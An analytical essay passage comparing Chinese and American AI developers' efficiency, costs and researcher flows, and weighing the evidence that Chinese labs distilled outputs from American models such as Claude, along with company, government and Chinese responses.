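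These methods work. DeepSeek reports that V4 Flash, before its final training, beat V3.2 on most of the company's tests, although it took about a quarter less compute than V3, the model DeepSeek developed into V3.2. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) claims that the model turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. That is a little below the working figure of threefold a year, so by Moonshot's own account its progress was normal for the industry.

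### Are Chinese developers more efficient?

Chinese methods can explain the missing factor only if Chinese developers are more efficient than American ones at the same date. The best evidence that they are is DeepSeek-V3, which did better than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests DeepSeek reported, with less than a tenth of the compute and only five months later. But Meta chose a simple design that uses every parameter for every token, and its model was not the best American one.

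American developers differ from one another in efficiency by similar amounts. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out a month later and used around a fifth of the training compute. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. It has almost 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but matches it on several benchmarks, thanks to careful selection of its training data. Grok 4 is therefore a poor baseline for measuring Chinese efficiency.

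Kimi K3 weakens the case further, because Moonshot caught up partly by building a very large model. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The blogger scaling01 guesses, from a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor, that Claude Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion and GPT-5.6 closer to 3 trillion, so K3's size is no sign of efficiency. scaling01 also finds that K3 needs more reasoning than American models to reach an answer. K3's public price is $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that Moonshot did not offer the model as a cheap substitute, whereas DeepSeek had offered R1 as one.

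### What the $5.6 million paid for

Much of the belief in exceptional Chinese efficiency goes back to the $5.6 million that many news reports in January 2025 gave as the cost of R1. That figure is DeepSeek's estimate for V3, the model R1 is based on. DeepSeek's calculation, which is sound, multiplies the 2.788 million chip-hours of V3's final training by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

DeepSeek said in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. The company trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which would have cost about $60 million at $30,000 each. DeepSeek later reported in *Nature* that the further training that turned V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, again counting only chip rental.

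Other developers' accounts suggest how much the experiments cost. Final training runs made up about 10% to 23% of the research computing budgets that Denain and Wu examined. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its research computing for V3 cost $25 million to $58 million, which is still cheap by American standards but five to ten times the famous figure.

The fair American comparison for the $5.6 million is also smaller than the billions that commentators cite. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He judged V3 about as good as American models seven to ten months older, and its cost roughly in line with the industry's usual decline. Amodei is a competitor who was arguing for stricter export controls, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. His numbers still fit the trend. If costs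 fall threefold a year, a model that costs $20 million to train would cost under $9 million nine months later.

### Why following costs less than leading

A follower can copy what others have published, and Chinese developers copy one another's work as much as American work. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on the earlier model, describes a form of compressed attention similar to DeepSeek-V3's. Researchers in the United States introduced a training method called Muon in 2024, and Moonshot worked out how to use it on large models and published the results, as Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight* reported. DeepSeek in turn used Muon to train most of V4.

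Published reports can also spare other developers expensive failures. While training V4, DeepSeek ran into sudden jumps in the loss, and restarting from an earlier point did not prevent new ones. Its report describes two remedies that worked, although DeepSeek does not fully understand why. A competitor with the same problem can now try those remedies first.

Even when a leader publishes nothing, its product shows competitors what is possible. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without disclosing how it was trained, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. The leader has to pay for failed approaches as well as the one that works, whereas a follower already knows which approach is worth funding. Failed approaches are expensive at the frontier because some ideas fail only at full scale. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that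 many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

This saving could be large enough to explain the missing factor of 1.6 to 3. If a leader spends 10% of its research computing on final runs and 90% on everything else, a follower that can skip half of the other work needs only 55% of the leader's computing, a saving of a factor of 1.8. Skipping three quarters saves a factor of 3.1. To account for the whole missing factor, the follower would have to avoid roughly two fifths to three quarters of the leader's experiments.

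Nobody has measured how many experiments Chinese developers avoid. Final training runs took up a larger share of research computing at Z.ai and MiniMax than at OpenAI. This is consistent with followers experimenting less, but the difference is small if MiniMax's video models are excluded. Chinese developers may also have saved work by training on the outputs of American models, which would count toward the same factor.

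People also carry methods between companies. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) observed that the leading developers had stopped publishing many details, so their advances spread mainly when employees changed jobs. Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google, moved to ByteDance in early 2025 to lead its work on foundation models. A year later ByteDance had the highest Chinese score on Arena, though his appointment alone can't explain that.

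### Efficiency helps the leader too

Cheaper training alone does not let a follower catch up. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets every developer, including the richest, get a better model for the same money. By the time the follower can afford to match the leader's old model, the leader has a better one.

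If capability rises by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, a sixfold compute advantage always adds about 0.30 units on Ho and colleagues' scale, however fast algorithms improve. Faster progress doesn't change that difference, but it shortens the lag in months because the frontier covers 0.30 units sooner. A narrow gap in months therefore partly reflects how fast the whole field is moving.

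Pilz and colleagues expect a follower to catch up where performance has a ceiling, because the leader can't go beyond it. The 2026 test results fit that prediction quite well. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in school mathematics, where neither had much room to improve, but was far behind on harder tests such as PortBench. Every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has been American, which also fits their expectation that the largest spenders reach new levels of performance first.

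Efficiency improvements may help the leader more than the follower. American companies can keep their best methods private while reading everything DeepSeek and Moonshot publish. Gundlach and colleagues also found that some improvements grow with scale. In their experiments, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute of an older design to reach a modest target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. They conclude that algorithmic progress has favored developers with more compute.

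That conclusion applies more to universities and small startups than to the leading Chinese companies. The experiments used tiny models, and the estimates for 2023 extrapolate from them across several orders of magnitude. China's disadvantage is less than one order of magnitude, and its developers already train at a scale where the known improvements work. The greater risk for them is that the next important improvement will work only in models larger than they can train. According to scaling01, several American companies are building models with around 10 trillion parameters. If these turn out to be much better, compute will matter more than it did in 2025.

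### Researchers

Good researchers can make up for some missing computing power by choosing better experiments, and China trains many of them itself. The Hoover Institution's study of DeepSeek found that more than half of its researchers had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. By Stanford HAI's count, China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. Citations are a weak measure of skill in training large models, but these numbers make it implausible that Chinese developers depend mainly on people trained in the United States.

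According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, and it fell 80% in the last year alone. A year earlier, then, it was still at about 55% of its 2017 level. That last drop came too late to have much influence on the models of March 2026. The figures also count only new arrivals, and the United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country in the data, which do not cover China. If the fall persists, it could weaken American research in the coming years, but it does little to explain why the lead was already narrow.

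## Weigh the claim that Chinese models learned from American ones

Chinese developers almost certainly trained on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, and some of them probably broke the American companies' rules to do so. How much their models gained is much less clear. If distillation accounted for everything that computing power and ordinary technical progress don't explain, it would have shortened China's lag by about three to six months. The true figure is probably lower, because Chinese developers also saved work by learning from published research.

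### From the teacher's answers to the student's weights

In distillation, developers train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In the original method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. The loss for one token is

$$L = -\sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

where *p_T(v)* and *p_S(v)* are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token *v*. If the teacher gives 60% to one word and 30% to a synonym, the student learns about both.

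Companies that sell access to closed models usually return only the finished text. The student model then learns only from the token the teacher chose at each step, as in ordinary training. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 essay in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, therefore treats today's distillation as a form of synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote.

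In one small project in 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents published by AsiaOne, describes the case. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

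A student model easily picks up the teacher's answer style and its skill on the kinds of task that the examples cover. The teacher's step-by-step reasoning traces are especially valuable. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today* that the data would be very hard to train on without them, and that distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where it has little data of its own. The student also picks up odd habits, which is how Lambert explains Chinese models that claim to be Claude. Such claims are weak evidence of deliberate copying, though, because a developer that trains on web pages will also collect text that Claude wrote.

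The teacher's skill on tasks outside the examples transfers much less well. Distillation also can't replace reinforcement learning. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the American AI company Zyphra, points out that a model has to learn from its own attempts during reinforcement learning. The developer still has to build varied problems and reliable ways to check the answers. Another model's answers can give the student a better starting point, but DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that a model can learn to reason without that starting point.

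### Law, contracts and alleged fraud

Distillation is not illegal, and American companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Developers can also learn from another company's open-weight model if the license allows it. The investment firm Sequoia Capital reports that the American startup Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 early in refining its own model, Inkling.

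OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models. A customer who ignores this restriction breaches a contract, which is not in itself a crime. More seriously, Anthropic alleges that Chinese laboratories used fraudulent accounts. The company does not sell commercial access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

American officials also call the practice theft of intellectual property. AI experts quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) replied that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. In *The Distillation Panic* (2026), Lambert objects to the term "distillation attacks" because it lumps a standard technique together with abusive access. He has a point, since a law against distillation in general would also restrict American developers.

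### What the American companies allege

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. According to Taipei Times (2026), the company accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reported that OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically.

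Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The token counts below use Lambert's guess of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged | Rough number of tokens | Main skills targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
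| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion | Reasoning, grading answers, handling politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Work as an agent, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130–325 billion | Coding as an agent, use of software tools |

Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from network addresses and data attached to the requests, and in some cases from what other companies had seen. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. It watched MiniMax's campaign while it was under way, and says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. These details make the accusation credible, but Anthropic's post does not include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the accusation. Anthropic also competes with all three companies and argues in the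 same post that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, which it supports.

Google has described a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

### The American government's case

The White House took up the accusations in April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale. In July he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

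In a joint advisory in September (2026), the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI went further. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring the distilled data.

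The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but the dates are puzzling. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the list includes models that came out later that year: Claude 3.7 in February, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, though August is late even for "mid-2025". The mistake doesn't disprove the accusation, but it is a reason not to accept the agencies' stronger conclusions on trust.

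By late autumn, the government had issued more accusations and advice than penalties. The agencies recommended that American companies watch for suspicious use, share what they find and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. That last measure could also give worse answers to customers wrongly suspected of distilling. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation.

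In October, members of Congress from both parties proposed a bill under which NIST would write guidance on countering distillation, according to Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and calling for Entity List sanctions.

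The companies have acted faster. Anthropic now limits how customers can edit conversations that contain a record of Claude's reasoning. For Claude Fable 5.2, the limit applies to every API account.

### The Chinese replies

None of the three laboratories accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Moonshot employee Randy Xian responded to the July accusation by joking that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July.

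This defense is weaker than it looks. By scaling01's count, Fable 5 had been on the market for 37 days when Moonshot announced K3. Five weeks is too short to train a model this large from scratch, but it could be enough to refine an existing one. Lambert, who is not defending Moonshot's commercial interests, still thinks the timing makes it unlikely that Fable 5 contributed to K3.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the September accusations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, accused Washington of a double standard and promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026) reported this in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state newspaper Global Times, and complained that the agencies had provided no evidence. They also cited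 the ministry's July statement that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The Thinking Machines case shows that this does happen, but Moonshot had published the weights of the model involved.

The two governments were slightly closer in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, an American official told Reuters. They made no concrete commitments. Chinese policy documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, but do not instruct companies to distill American models.

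### How large the effect could be

An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, citing engineering, algorithms, data and model design as well as distillation. Neither side has offered an experiment that isolates the effect of distillation. That would mean training the same model with and without outputs from American models and comparing the two versions on tests absent from their training data.

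DeepSeek's R1 paper includes a related experiment with a Chinese teacher model. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, and it scored 72.6% on a school mathematics competition. The same base model scored 47.0% after reinforcement learning without a teacher, and R1 itself scored 79.8%. Distillation can therefore help a great deal, but the conditions here were favorable because the student was small, DeepSeek had full access to the teacher's reasoning, and the test was close to the training examples. A frontier developer that can do its own reinforcement learning well should gain less.

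Lambert estimates that the alleged Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges total 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. The higher figure is only about 1% of the 33 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek trained V4 Pro. But distilled answers are mostly useful in post-training, where datasets are far smaller. Lambert and his colleagues used 20 billion tokens for one post-training stage of the American model Olmo 3, many times fewer than even his lower estimate for the exchanges. He concludes that this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but doubts that it was crucial. He considers the DeepSeek exchanges negligible.

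The volume of alleged distillation also doesn't match developers' success very well. Anthropic attributes almost 90 times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to DeepSeek, but MiniMax has not become China's leading developer. The top Chinese model in the AI Index comparison came from ByteDance, which neither Anthropic nor the three agencies named. ByteDance may have distilled American models without anyone noticing or reporting it, but on the public evidence, the accusations do not directly explain the 2.7% gap.

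The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is the closest thing to a natural experiment. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly to blame. Z.ai had planned to release the model in November, and until the new restrictions on renting chips, it still hoped to do so by the end of the year. If the source is right, stronger safeguards delayed the model by a month or two at most, and they were only part of the cause. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts that a complete cutoff would be a temporary setback, worse for independent laboratories than for large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

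Distillation alone is also unlikely to put a follower ahead, because the student mostly learns what its teacher can already do. Lambert recalls, however, that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once better than the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. A student can also combine the strengths of several teachers, and the agencies accuse Chinese companies of trying this. But no Chinese model has led the ECI since 2023, so if Chinese developers have tried it, it has not yet put them ahead.

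### A pattern with several causes

A model that depended heavily on distillation should do well on familiar tasks and worse on unfamiliar ones. Kratsios made a similar point in his April memo, writing that distilled products can "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks", according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits this pattern, since it does well in school mathematics and much worse on held-out tests.

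The same pattern would appear if a developer trained hard for public benchmarks without using American outputs. It would also appear if the developer had less computing power, because a weaker model can match a stronger one on easy tests and still fail on hard ones.

A Chinese model's strength in the skills that the alleged campaigns targeted would be more specific evidence. Kimi K3 did much better at coding and agent work than on very hard mathematics, and Anthropic says Moonshot had sought those two stronger skills from Claude. But customers also pay for those skills, so Moonshot had good reason to concentrate on them anyway.

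The most convincing evidence would be a slowdown in Chinese progress after American companies blocked distillation, with nothing else changing. But the United States restricted chip rentals in the same autumn that Anthropic tightened its safeguards, so either change could explain a slowdown in early 2027.

### Who paid for the performance

At mid-range assumptions about technical progress and growth in computing power, Chinese developers did as well as if they had had 1.6 to 3 times the computing power they really had. Suppose distillation supplied that whole factor. With requirements falling threefold a year and budgets growing 3.3-fold, the lag without it would be longer by

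$$\frac{\ln 1.6}{\ln 3 + \ln 3.3} \approx 0.2 \text{ years} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3 + \ln 3.3} \approx 0.5 \text{ years}$$

China would then be about nine to twelve months behind instead of six. Distillation could contribute more than this if Chinese developers are otherwise less efficient than American ones, for instance because they train on worse chips, since it would also be making up for that weakness. But published research and the example of working products must account for some of the same factor, which lowers the estimate.

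If the effect is near the top of that range, part of the American research budget also paid for Chinese performance. OpenAI and Anthropic spent billions of dollars on the research behind the teacher models, but those models' outputs were cheap. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax would have cost $2 million to $5 million, compared with the $142 million MiniMax spent on computing power for research and training in the first nine months of 2025. A comparison of national budgets counts the whole cost of the teacher models as American spending, and counts everything the student models learned from them as Chinese performance.

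But distillation saves Chinese developers less than the Americans spend on research, because it is not the only source of good training examples. Western laboratories pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars for worked answers from human experts. The Zyphra essay argues that Chinese developers could hire experts at home and that they use American models mainly because doing so is much cheaper. On that view, distillation saves them the difference between the two prices, and losing it would raise their costs but not stop their progress.

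*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers whose products run on Chinese open-weight models, so Chinese research budgets have also paid for some American performance.
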